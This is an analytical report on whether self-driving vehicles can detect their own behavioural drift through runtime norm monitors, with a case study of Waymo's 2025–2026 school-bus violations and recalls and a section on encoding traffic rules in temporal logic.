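# Whether a self-driving vehicle can detect its own behavioural drift by checking its conduct against declared norms

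## Norms, runtime monitors and behavioural drift

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that drives a vehicle in place of a person. Such systems already carry passengers on public roads. At the end of November 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that it did so because its robotaxis had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

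Declared norms are rules that developers state in advance for how their vehicles will behave, such as stopping at red lights, keeping a minimum distance from the car in front, and giving way to pedestrians on a crossing. Normative consistency is agreement between these norms and what the vehicle does. Software that tests this agreement while the vehicle drives is called a runtime monitor, and a monitor that runs on the vehicle it checks is a self-monitor.

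A self-driving vehicle's behaviour changes after launch as developers retrain models and release new software, sensors age, and roads change. Some of these changes make the driving worse in ways that no engineer thought to look for. A vehicle that could detect this by checking its conduct against its norms might give a warning before there is a crash or a complaint. It is hard to say whether a vehicle can do this, partly because "norm", "drift" and "unexpected" can each mean several things.

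*Monitoring norms*, a survey by Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith that covers fields from sociology to software engineering, defines a norm as an expected behaviour in a social setting, and norm monitoring as determining whether an individual adheres to a set of norms. Norms in this sense include more than laws. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), which proposes a driving test for automated vehicles, adopts a definition of competent driving that includes obeying traffic laws and "following reasonable road etiquette". Software can only test a norm that someone has turned into a check, meaning a version precise enough to decide from recorded data whether the vehicle kept it. It is fairly easy to write such a check for stopping at a red light, but not for most etiquette.

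### One red light, from sensor to verdict

Most driving systems split the work among modules. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) organises its survey of rule-following methods around the usual division. Perception turns readings from cameras, radar and laser scanners into a description of the vehicle's surroundings. Prediction estimates what other road users and the traffic lights will do over the next few seconds. Planning chooses a path and a speed. A control module then converts the plan into braking, acceleration and steering.

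Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2024), in *REDriver*, work through an approach to a junction in the format of Apollo, an open-source driving system. The light ahead is green. The system predicts that it will be yellow in two seconds and red in eight. Planning produces a list of waypoints, each with a position and a speed (a real list has hundreds, the example has five). Put next to the predicted light, the plan looks like this:

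| Seconds ahead | Predicted light | Distance to stop line (m) | Planned speed (m/s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | green | 44 | 7.01 |
| 2 | yellow | 30.66 | 6.13 |
| 4 | yellow | 19.17 | 5.44 |
| 6 | yellow | 8.15 | 5.09 |
| 8 | red | −0.75 | 3.89 |

REDriver, the monitor that Sun and colleagues built, sits between planning and control. It reads the plan and the predictions, merges them into a single trace like the one above, and tests the trace against Chinese traffic law. For a vehicle that is not turning right, the red-light rule becomes:

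always: if the light is red and d < 2 m, then v < 0.5 m/s at some moment in the next 3 s

Here d is the distance to the stop line or the junction, and v is the vehicle's speed. The law only prohibits passing on red. The two metres, the half metre per second and the three seconds were added to make the text decidable.

At second eight the condition is true because the light is red and the vehicle is already 0.75 m past the line. It is moving at 3.89 m/s, and the plan never slows it to 0.5 m/s after that. A monitor reading this plan can therefore report a likely violation. REDriver also computes a signed number for how far a trace is from breaking a rule. For the speed condition alone, that number is 0.5 − 3.89 = −3.39 m/s, and a vehicle that had slowed to 0.4 m/s would score +0.1 m/s. When a violation looks likely, REDriver alters the plan before it reaches the control module, so that the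 vehicle brakes harder or earlier and, if the change works, stops.

REDriver judges what the vehicle is about to do, but for drift, what it has actually done matters more. In *Online legal driving behavior monitoring for self-driving vehicles*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) describe a monitor they built to judge this, as a tool for "self-assessment of driving behavior". They installed it on a computer in a commercial vehicle from the Chinese maker FAW Jiefang, where it received the vehicle's state and trajectory, the state of surrounding objects, and map data over the vehicle's internal network. Each computation took about 1.3 milliseconds. The monitor also distinguishes between types of traffic-light violation. Across 12,994 monitored cases in recordings of human drivers at four Chinese junctions, it found 545 vehicles that ran the red light and 471 that stood on the stop line during red,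 and it counted the same two faults separately for yellow.

Each check in this monitor has a trigger, which is the set of conditions under which the article of law applies. The check runs only when the trigger is active, so at any moment a rule is kept, broken or not applicable. A log with no violations may consist largely of "not applicable" results.

Both monitors get their information about the world from the driving system they are checking. Sun and colleagues explicitly assume that the sensor data is accurate.

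A monitor has less to read in an end-to-end design, where a single neural network turns camera images into steering commands, with no explicit list of cars and lights in between unless the developer adds one. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs onboard software at Waymo and has a commercial interest in the claim, says that competitors increasingly rely on such systems and that this introduces risks. Waymo (2026) describes its own solution as a separate onboard validation layer, also AI-based, that monitors every trajectory the driving software proposes.

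### The vehicle, the company and the outsider

Three parties can watch a self-driving vehicle for signs of drift, and they see different things.

The vehicle has immediate access to its own sensor readings and internal states in full detail, but only for its own journeys. The company has records from the whole fleet and time to study them, with staff who can watch video and simulators that can replay incidents. Its review of that data away from the vehicle is called field monitoring. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) calls the company's driving software the Driver and the software that evaluates its performance the Critic, and notes that the same underlying AI model powers both. Outsiders, such as police, other drivers, bus operators and regulators, see the vehicle's conduct from the street but usually can't see how the software interpreted the scene. They can still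 detect possible problems from conduct alone. After Waymo's 2025 recall over robotaxis that drove past stopped school buses, the US road-safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents came after the date of the remedy, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

Whether a monitor is a self-monitor or an outside check depends on whose data it uses, rather than where it is installed. Dastani and colleagues distinguish internal monitors, which are part of the system they watch, from external ones, but a monitor inside a vehicle can still get data from elsewhere. Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, put a compliance monitor in the boot of each vehicle at a Chinese national competition for automated driving. The surrounding traffic was virtual, injected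 onto a real road, and the monitor received the trajectories of the virtual cars directly, so it did not have to rely on the vehicle's perception to know where they were. The truck-mounted monitor of Yu and colleagues had no such second source.

Dastani and colleagues call a monitor partial when two different courses of events can be indistinguishable to it. Someone reading a log that records speed and position but not light colours is a partial monitor for the red-light rule, because a vehicle that crosses on red leaves the same record as one that crosses on green. A bystander's phone video may show the light's colour but not whether the software detected the light.

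### What counts as drift

Behavioural drift is a lasting change in how a vehicle behaves in a given kind of situation, measured against a stated reference. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) gives a strict definition for software agents (programs that carry out tasks with the help of a language model). Drift begins at step d, the onset, if the agent's actions matched some acceptable way of doing the task before d but match none from d onwards. The paper adds that an agent may return to the proper course by luck for a few steps before straying again.

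For vehicles, the natural unit for measuring drift is a repeated encounter with the same kind of situation. In a kind of situation s, such as a red light on a dry road with no car ahead, a feature of conduct b, such as the speed at the stop line, has a distribution P(b | s) over any period of driving. The vehicle has drifted in s if, from some onset, P(b | s) differs from the baseline (the earlier behaviour used for comparison) by more than a stated margin, and the difference persists.

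The declared norm is the other possible reference. Checking against a norm requires no history, so it can assess a single day's driving but cannot by itself show that anything has changed. Computer security has had the same division for decades. Dastani and colleagues describe two traditions in intrusion detection, one that looks for signs of known attacks and one that looks for departures from a system's normal state. Norm checks resemble the first and baseline comparisons the second, and the two give different results in the cases below.

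A vehicle that has broken a rule since its first day is violating a norm but has not drifted. In the competition that Jian and colleagues monitored, 85 per cent of the 20 systems made illegal manoeuvres across lane markings, such as crossing double yellow lines, and more than half failed to yield properly to road users with priority. These figures show violations, but they cannot show drift because one competition gives no earlier period to compare with. If a system had always crossed solid lines, a detector that learned "normal" from that system's own history would treat the crossings as normal.

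In the reverse case, a vehicle becomes more assertive but stays legal. One of the Chinese articles that Yu and colleagues encode sets a minimum distance of 50 metres to the vehicle in front on highways at speeds below 100 km/h. A vehicle that used to keep 80 metres and now keeps 55 would have drifted, but it would pass the check every time. A monitor that logs the margin as well as the verdict would show a fall from 30 metres to 5. Other drivers may well notice the change. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025) had people merge onto a simulated highway alongside an automated vehicle and asked how they perceived its driving, including how aggressive or predictable it was. They argue that the usual measures, such as collision avoidance and lane-keeping efficiency, largely overlook how people perceive these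 encounters.

The law can also change while the vehicle's behaviour stays the same. Jian and colleagues point out that legal revisions take effect on set dates and that vehicles have to switch promptly. If a city cuts a speed limit from 50 to 30 km/h and the vehicle keeps driving at 48, P(b | s) is unchanged, so its behaviour has not drifted, but it now breaks the limit on every trip down that street. A monitor with updated checks will report a sudden jump in violations, while one with the old checks will report nothing. Neither result is evidence about the driving software, because only the norm changed.

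A software release can change a vehicle's conduct overnight. The definition of drift sets no speed, so a lasting change of this kind qualifies, even when it is deliberate and for the better. According to Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026), Waymo updated its software in mid-2026 so that its vehicles would stay out of closed freeway construction zones. If the update worked in part (closed freeway lanes were back in the recall notices by November), the improvement was drift. Releases also make it harder to choose a baseline. A developer who resets the baseline with each release will never see a change that a release caused, and a vehicle that compares itself with others in the fleet learns little if they all received the same update.

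Earlier behaviour, then, determines whether there is drift. The norm determines whether the drift is for the worse, at least where a norm exists.

### Three things that resemble drift

A component fault is a defect in a part. Gadd's *Understanding and controlling deviations from required behaviour*, guidance for engineers from the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, lists lens flare and matter stuck to a lens among the sensor problems that can make a vehicle deviate from its required behaviour. A dirty lens may cause drift unless the radar compensates. Drift can also occur when every part is working, for example after a software release.

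Drift is a pattern over many events, so neither a single violation nor a single clean stop at a red light can show whether a vehicle is drifting. A violation may even be the right choice. Manas and colleagues describe "rulebooks", which rank norms by importance so that a vehicle may cross a line to avoid hitting an obstacle.

A change in the environment is the most misleading of the three, because it alters the same violation figures as behavioural drift. Yu and colleagues ran their monitor over recordings from four Chinese highways, and it flagged 95 per cent of the vehicles it checked for speed as violators. Traffic was slightly congested, and most vehicles could not reach the left lane's minimum speed of 100 km/h.

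The definition of drift fixes the kind of situation because a vehicle's overall violation rate can change when only its mix of situations changes. The overall rate is the average of the rates in each kind of situation, weighted by that kind's share of driving. Suppose a vehicle breaks a rule in 1 per cent of encounters in construction zones and 0.1 per cent elsewhere. If construction zones grow from 5 to 20 per cent of its encounters, the overall rate rises from 0.145 to 0.28 per cent, even though the vehicle drives the same way as before in both places.

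How finely to divide driving situations is a judgement call. If the categories are coarse, a change in the traffic can look like a change in the vehicle's behaviour. Jian and colleagues cut 5,897 recorded scenarios into 104,608 short segments and found 896 distinct combinations of road, signal and traffic features among them. Using each combination as a category would leave many categories with few encounters.

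### Three senses of "unexpected"

The drift that matters most is the kind the designers did not expect, and that phrase hides three different situations.

A vehicle can break a familiar rule for a new reason. Geo News reported that Waymo's vehicles drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones in more than a dozen incidents in California and Arizona from early April 2026, though the rule that vehicles must obey closure signs is well known in the industry. A check on conduct needs only the rule and the facts to detect such a breach, so it can work without a theory of the cause.

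In other cases the situation is new, but a general rule still covers it. Waymo's May 2026 recall is close to such a case. A vehicle with nobody in it drove into a flooded lane in San Antonio during extreme weather, and the company then reviewed similar cases involving high speeds and impassable water. The general duty not to drive into a place one cannot safely cross applies even if the traffic code doesn't mention that particular lane. The difficulty is deciding from sensor data that the duty applies. Gadd describes two ways this kind of problem can arise. A hand-written rulebook may be incomplete, or a learned component may meet scenes unlike its training data, which engineers call out-of-distribution inputs.

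Some deviations break no written rule. A vehicle might begin to wait four seconds after a light turns green, merge lawfully but in a way other drivers cannot interpret, or drive more assertively while staying within the law. The developer may regard all of this as bad driving and still have no check that detects it.

### The inference under test

The absence of alarms from a monitor matters because people rely on it when they judge whether a system is safe. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A developer can attach safety performance indicators to the claims in a safety case. Each indicator is a measured quantity with a threshold, and a breach of the threshold puts the claim in doubt. The output of a self-monitor is an obvious candidate for such an indicator.

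A monitor that reports nothing unusual rules out behavioural drift only if drift would have produced a report. That condition depends on five premises.

1. The checks express the norms. If the coded red-light rule differs from the rule the developer declared, a vehicle can satisfy the one and break the other.

2. The records hold the deciding facts. For the red light these are the true colour of the signal, the position of the line and the vehicle's speed, as they were on the road and not merely as the driving software estimated them.

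3. The vehicle has met the situation often enough for a change to show. Ten clean stops are compatible with a great many underlying violation rates.

4. Something else catches the deviations that break no check. One candidate is the kind of monitor in *Confidence‐driven weighted retraining for predicting safety‐critical failures in autonomous driving systems*, which ignores rules altogether, gives each sensor input a score for how unexpected it is, and treats inputs above a threshold as unsupported.

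5. The developer knows the monitor's own error rates, and those rates are stable. Sensitivity is the share of real violations that the monitor reports; the false-alarm rate is the share of compliant episodes that it wrongly reports as violations. Suppose a vehicle meets 1,000 red lights a month, runs 2 per cent of them, and carries a monitor with a sensitivity of 90 per cent and no false alarms. The log shows 18 violations. After an update the vehicle runs 4 per cent, and the same update halves the monitor's sensitivity to 45 per cent. The log still shows 18.

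## Waymo's robotaxis and school buses, 2025 to 2026

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's driverless cars began to drive past school buses that had stopped for children. An American school bus has flashing red lights and a stop sign, called the stop arm, that swings out from its side while passengers get on or off. All 50 states require drivers to stop for these signals, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software following school bus*. The cars usually slowed or stopped at first but then broke the rule, for a reason that nobody at the company seems to have foreseen.

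Most public information about the cause comes from Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles. Waymo filed it on 10 December with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. The report is Waymo's account of its own fault, but parts of it can be checked against records from a school district and two federal agencies.

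### How a change to prediction affected stopping

Waymo's software already had features that keep its cars from holding up priority vehicles, a category in which the company includes public buses and school buses. On 20 August 2025 Waymo released a version with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do, and it deployed that version broadly in mid-September. At a school bus, Waymo explains, the old features and the new method could combine like this:

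1. The bus stops with its lights flashing or its stop arm out, and the Waymo slows or stops for it.
2. While the car is yielding, the system estimates whether it is in the way of the bus or of another priority vehicle. With the new prediction method, it sometimes concludes that it is.
3. The older feature now applies, so the car moves off in order to stop being an obstruction.
4. The bus's signals are still active, and the car passes it illegally.

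Waymo does not explain what the new predictions got wrong. One guess is that the software began to predict that stationary buses would pull away, which would make any car waiting in front of one look like an obstacle.

If Waymo is right that the behaviour first appeared with the August release, it counts as behavioural drift, even though it was a side effect. Nothing in the filing suggests that anyone meant to change how the cars behave at school buses. Engineers changed one part of the software, which altered the inputs to an older, unchanged feature, and that feature then sent the cars past the buses. Neither part was specifically about school buses, so someone listing the release's changes would have written down "prediction" and might never have thought of stop arms.

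One norm required the car to stay stopped for a school bus with active signals, and another required it to keep out of the way of priority vehicles. These didn't conflict on the road, because a bus with its stop arm out is not trying to leave. The conflict existed only in the software's estimate of the situation, and the software then favoured the wrong norm. A rulebook of the kind that Manas and colleagues describe, with the law on school buses ranked above courtesy to other vehicles, would have kept the car in place even with a bad prediction. Waymo made a similar change, so that moving out of another vehicle's way no longer takes priority over staying put for a school bus. The company mentions no correction to the predictions, though the update also included other, unspecified improvements to behaviour around school buses.

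In principle, a self-monitor could have detected this fault. The car was already yielding to the bus, so its software had presumably registered the signals, and a check that the car stays stopped until the stop arm retracts would have flagged a violation as soon as the car moved. A check for not obstructing priority vehicles would not have flagged one. The filings contain nothing about what any monitor on the vehicle reported, or whether one was testing this norm. Waymo left blank the recall form's heading for any warning that can occur, but this is only weak evidence that there was no warning, since the form is a standard one for all vehicle defects. The cars may have had no such check, or one that failed to flag the violation. A check may also have flagged it and its reports reached Waymo's staff through field monitoring.

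### Who noticed, and when

The first event that Waymo attributes to the fault took place on 22 September 2025, when one of its cars slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo's field monitoring found the event, although nobody issued a citation. It is unclear how quickly the monitoring found it, because Waymo does not say when anyone reviewed the event. Waymo determined only later that this was the first known case.

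On the same day, a Waymo in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus while children were getting off. WXIA-TV, a local station, showed a video of a Waymo driving around a school bus that month, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the federal investigation on 17 October, cites media reports as the reason and lists a single incident. According to NHTSA, the car approached from a side street on the bus's right and stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, past the extended stop arm.

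Neither NHTSA's opening document nor Waymo's recall report identifies the two events of 22 September as the same incident, and the descriptions differ, since one car slowed to 5 mph and the other stopped. Waymo's explanation of the Atlanta case also doesn't match the recalled fault. According to the company's account in NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, the bus was blocking a driveway the car was leaving, and the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible. If so, a self-monitor that relied on the car's own sensors would have found no active signals and reported no violation.

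In Austin, Texas, the evidence came from cameras on school buses. The school district had installed them on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports that footage of suspected violations goes automatically to BusPatrol, the company behind the system. Each bus therefore carries a monitor for one traffic rule that shares no sensors with the cars it checks.

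Even so, the district did not see the pattern at first. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* quotes Travis Pickford, the district's assistant chief of police, as saying that bus drivers had told the district nothing about Waymo's cars. The Atlanta case prompted the district to review its camera footage, and it found the violations there. Until then, nobody had sorted the footage by who was driving.

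Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while analysing what the company called "increased rates" of its cars passing school buses with their stop arms out. On 30 October its Field Safety Committee decided to release a fix outside the normal release schedule, and the company installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December its Safety Board reviewed the matter, including figures on how often human drivers pass school buses improperly, and decided to conduct a recall.

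This is a fairly good result for company monitoring. Waymo evidently had a count of the violations and a baseline to compare it with, and it traced the increase to an interaction between two parts of its software. But it was not fast. Waymo decided to send out a hotfix about six weeks after the broad deployment in mid-September, and the last car had it about nine weeks after that deployment. At NHTSA's figure of roughly two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 18 million miles in those nine weeks.

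The record also doesn't show that Waymo's monitoring would have found the problem without outside prompting. By October the Atlanta video was public, a federal investigation was starting, and some of Waymo's cars had already committed violations that led to citations. Austin sends citations to the registered owner, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, and Waymo is the registered owner of these cars. Any of this could have prompted the October analysis. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, NHTSA asked how Waymo had first learned of each incident and, for those it had found internally, by what process. It also asked how Waymo monitors its system's ability to obey signals mounted on buses.

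Outsiders learned of the fix slowly. On 24 November 2025, a week after Waymo had finished installing it, the director of NHTSA's defects office was still asking Waymo by email whether a fix existed and whether the company planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

### Twelve citations, nineteen violations

Several counts of these incidents exist, and they measure different things. In *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter sent to Waymo on 20 November, the Austin Independent School District reported 19 violations since the start of the school year. Waymo's recall report three weeks later gave 12 citations.

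| Count | Who counted | Period | What is in it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | Waymo | 25 September to 14 November 2025 | Citations that the company links to the recalled fault |
| 19 | Austin ISD | 19 August to 14 November 2025 | Illegal passes by Waymo cars on the district's bus cameras, whatever the cause |
| 24 | Austin ISD, in School Transportation News | August 2025 to mid-January 2026 | The same, continued past the fix |
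| 6 | Atlanta's public schools, in CBS News | Up to 5 December 2025 | Illegal passes that the district knew of |

The district's count of 19 starts more than five weeks before Waymo's count of 12. It also includes passes with any cause, while Waymo's includes only those that led to a citation and that the company traced to this one fault. Waymo does not say in which cities its 12 citations arose, so subtracting 12 from 19 does not give the number of Austin cases with another cause. Some of Austin's cases may well have had another cause, however. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, told School Transportation News that some of the cars did not stop at all before passing, whereas Waymo's description of the fault covers cars that were stopped or stopping and then moved off too early.

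The dates of the earliest Austin cases help show whether this was drift. If several fell before mid-September, when the August release reached most of the fleet, the cars were already passing buses and the release at most made them do it more often. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, asks whether the incidents were new or had been happening all along, and argues that either answer is awkward for Waymo. If the behaviour was old, the company either did not know about it or did not act until the publicity. If it was new, the safety record from earlier miles belonged to different software and did not predict how this version would behave around school buses. In December, NHTSA requested the software version involved in each incident, which would settle whether the behaviour was new.

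The district's letter is less convincing on whether the fix had failed. Waymo told the district on 5 November that software updates were in place, and the district pointed out that five violations had happened since. But Waymo didn't finish installing the update until 17 November, three days after the last of the 19 violations, so the cars involved may have been running the old software. Waymo's reassurance was premature, but the five violations don't show that the new software was faulty.

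Later cases are better evidence because Waymo said every affected car had the update by then. In Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*, the district said that on 1 December a Waymo passed a bus that had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute. In early December the district lent Waymo its parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test with two of its cars. More violations followed, bringing the count to at least 22 by 19 December, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* (2026). In the same article, Waymo describes the test as a joint collection of data on "various light patterns and conditions", which suggests the company was by then also looking at how well its cars recognise the lights, a separate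 problem from what they do once they have stopped.

Austin's rate fell from the 1.5 violations a week that the district reported in November to about 0.6 a week, based on the five further cases up to mid-January. But the later period included the winter holidays, and neither figure accounts for how often Waymo's cars met a school bus.

All of these counts include only incidents that somebody recorded. Austin's cameras cover only Austin's buses, and Koopman points out that the Atlanta reports depended on people who happened to witness a violation. Comparing two overlapping lists can give an estimate of how many incidents both missed, but only if the lists identify individual incidents.

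### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

One of the later Austin incidents, at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, had a quite different cause from the one in the recall report. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and issues recommendations but does not regulate, has been looking into the Austin incidents. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of this one.

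A school bus had stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. An unoccupied Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus on the bus's side of the road. The Waymo's software sent a question to remote assistance, the staff who advise the cars: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus while the Waymo waited for an answer. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the extended stop arms. The car behind it followed, bringing the number of vehicles that passed the bus to six. There was no crash.

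The software acted correctly until the agent answered. It stopped when other drivers did not, and it asked the agent about the fact that mattered. The mistake was a person's, which makes this case much harder for a self-monitor to detect than the recalled fault. Suppose the car had been checking that it stays stopped for a school bus with active signals. If the software took the agent's answer as fact, the check would have changed from "kept" to "not applicable" when the car set off, and the log would show no violation. NTSB's account doesn't cover how the car recorded the answer. Video evidence exposed the error, and the bus had its own stop-arm cameras.

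The preliminary account does not link this event to the August release, but the event shows that a vehicle's conduct can depend on people and systems that are not on board. If remote staff became less accurate, for example because of a new interface or weaker training, the cars' behaviour at school buses would get worse without any change to the driving software. NHTSA allowed for this in its December request by defining the system under investigation to include related systems off the vehicle and asking Waymo to describe in detail the role of remote assistance around stopped school buses.

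### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has worked. Its opening text refers to "a large number of reported incidents" of Waymo's cars passing stopped school buses. Most of the incidents NHTSA identified during its first investigation happened after 17 November 2025, the date Waymo completed the remedy. The agency will assess whether the remedy was adequate and look for the causes of the later incidents. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

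The opening text gives no totals. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a post on a small news site, describes a longer NHTSA document that lists eight traffic citations from the Austin district and marks the manufacturer's figures and the total as confidential. If NHTSA's earlier incidents include all 19 that Austin had recorded by 14 November, at least 20 more must have come afterwards to make a majority. Austin had found only five of those by mid-January, so the rest would have come later or from other places.

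A majority of incidents after the remedy date doesn't show that the remedy made no difference. Austin's count began 13 weeks before that date, and the period after it was probably longer. If Waymo's cars had passed buses at a constant rate from 19 August 2025 to the end of March 2026, about 60 per cent of the incidents would have come after the remedy. A modest improvement could also have left a majority after that date. NHTSA's finding does show that the remedy didn't end the violations, but not whether the later cases came from the recalled fault or from others, such as the one in January.

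In a reply quoted by Reuters in November 2026, Waymo said it had made "significant improvements" to its cars' behaviour around school buses and had "received no citations since March 2026". The quoted reply does not compare the cars with human drivers around school buses, as Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, did in 2025. He said he believed that the November 2025 updates had improved performance "to a level better than human drivers", according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025). After the December violations, a spokesperson told The Independent that Waymo was invested in demonstrating performance that exceeds human-driven vehicles, which is closer to an aim than a result. Later in November 2026, The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) reported that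 Waymo still claimed its cars outperform human benchmarks in general.

Koopman thinks instead that Waymo's record at school buses was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers, an estimate he describes as back-of-the-envelope. Either claim could be right. Deciding between them requires the number of violations per encounter with a stopped school bus, for both Waymo and human drivers. Peña said in January 2026 that Waymo's cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week across the country (quoted in Education Week, 2026), but that figure is too imprecise to calculate a rate. In Austin, cameras now catch human drivers passing school buses illegally a little over 7,000 times a year, but the number of times drivers met a stopped bus and waited is missing. NHTSA asked Waymo for data on each vehicle's encounters.

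The absence of citations since March is stronger evidence of improvement in places where violations were likely to be recorded. Schools close for the summer, so Waymo's cars had few school buses to pass in several of those months. A citation also requires a camera or a witness, and someone who decides to issue it. In Austin, cameras caught 24 violations in the first five months of the school year, so the lack of citations there is some evidence of improvement if the cameras kept running as before. In a city whose buses carry no cameras, Waymo's cars could keep passing them illegally at the old rate and receive very few citations.

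## Turning traffic norms into checks a vehicle can run

Most drivers understand that they must stop for a school bus with its signals on. A software check also has to specify where the car must be to count as having passed the bus, and what applies if the lights come on when the car is already alongside. If whoever writes the check defines these details poorly, the vehicle can break the law without the check recording a violation.

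### From an article of law to a verdict

Yu and colleagues, whose monitor ran on a Chinese commercial vehicle, started from the driving chapter of China's road traffic regulation. The chapter has 49 articles, 25 of which concern how a motor vehicle drives. Many of these contain several duties, so the group split them into 93 smaller articles.

One of the articles states that a driver on a highway "shall not drive over or on the dividing line of vehicle lanes". Taken literally, this bans changing lanes. *No driver, No Regulation?* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, reads it as a ban on staying on the line for a long time. The group then wrote this rule as a trigger and a judgement. The trigger is that the vehicle's outline overlaps a lane line, and the judgement is that the overlap has lasted no more than six seconds, a limit that does not come from the article.

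Some duties depend on the intended manoeuvre. Overtaking on the right is illegal under these rules, but moving into the right-hand lane is not, and the two can look identical at first. The 2022 monitor used the driving system's own decisions to tell them apart. The group's recordings of human traffic contained no decisions, so the group had to infer them. A sideways speed above 0.25 m/s counted as a lane change, and a lane change counted as overtaking if a slower vehicle was less than 20 seconds ahead. The 2024 monitor uses only the vehicle's actual movements.

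The two versions also differ on following distance, for which the law gives exact numbers. Chinese law requires a gap of at least 100 metres on highways at speeds over 100 km/h, and at least 50 metres at lower speeds. The 2022 formula covers both requirements, but the one in the 2024 paper covers only the lower speeds. A vehicle travelling at 105 km/h, 60 metres behind another, breaks the law and fails the 2022 check, but the 2024 check does not apply to it. The 2024 paper presents its articles as examples, so the omission may well be deliberate. In a deployed monitor, it would be hard to notice because the log would show no following-distance violations above 100 km/h.

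### The stopped-bus rule in symbols

Researchers usually write these rules in temporal logic, a family of formal languages for statements about what is true over time. It combines the ordinary "and" (∧), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→) with operators such as G (at every moment), F (at some moment) and U (until). In metric temporal logic, which Yu and colleagues use, operators can have time limits, so G[0,10] means "throughout the next ten seconds".

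A first attempt at the school bus rule might be: if the vehicle has stopped for a bus with active signals, it stays stopped until the signals go off. In symbols:

G[(stopped ∧ active) → (stopped U ¬active)]

This formula would flag the fault behind Waymo's recall whenever the car came to a full stop and then moved off too early. But some of Waymo's cars in Austin reportedly never stopped. For those cars "stopped" is never true, so the formula never applies and an illegal pass counts as compliance.

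A better version uses the car's position. Let x be the distance in metres from the front of the car to the near end of the bus, so that x is positive until the car reaches the bus:

G[(active ∧ x > 0) → (x > 0 W ¬active)]

Under this formula, if the signals are on and the car has not reached the bus, it must not reach the bus until the signals go off. The x > 0 on the left exempts a car that was already alongside when the lights came on. W is a weaker form of "until" that doesn't require the signals ever to go off. By contrast, U with a 60-second limit would wrongly report a violation if a car waited 90 seconds behind a loading bus.

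The second formula still doesn't quite match the law, since a car could satisfy it by creeping towards the bus without ever stopping. A developer could add a clause requiring the car to stop, but would then have to decide how slow counts as stopped and how close to the bus the car must stop.

### Margins as well as verdicts

A verdict of "kept" or "broken" leaves out how close the vehicle came to the limit. Signal temporal logic gives each formula a robustness value, a signed margin like the −3.39 m/s in the red-light example, which is positive if the vehicle keeps the rule and negative if it breaks it. Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *SENTIL*, which describes an open-source monitor of that name, give the rules for calculating it:

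- For a comparison such as "gap > 50 m", subtract the limit from the measured value.
- For "not", reverse the sign.
- For "and", take the smaller of the two values, and for "or" the larger.
- For "at every moment", take the smallest value in the time window, and for "at some moment" the largest.
- For "if A then B", take the larger of −A and B.

Suppose a vehicle must always keep a gap of more than 50 metres, and four readings give 62, 57, 53 and 58 metres. The margins are 12, 7, 3 and 8 metres, so the robustness value is 3 metres.

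The rule for calculating the robustness value of "if A then B" can give odd results. For example, the norm might be "if the speed is below 100 km/h, the gap is more than 50 m", and a vehicle might be doing 99 km/h with a gap of 45 m. A has a value of 1 and B has a value of −5, so the robustness value is the larger of −1 and −5, which is −1. The gap is 5 m too short, but the formula scores −1 because the norm would no longer apply if the vehicle drove 1 km/h faster. The calculation also compares kilometres per hour with metres. A developer who wants to follow margins over time is better off logging the gap's margin separately.

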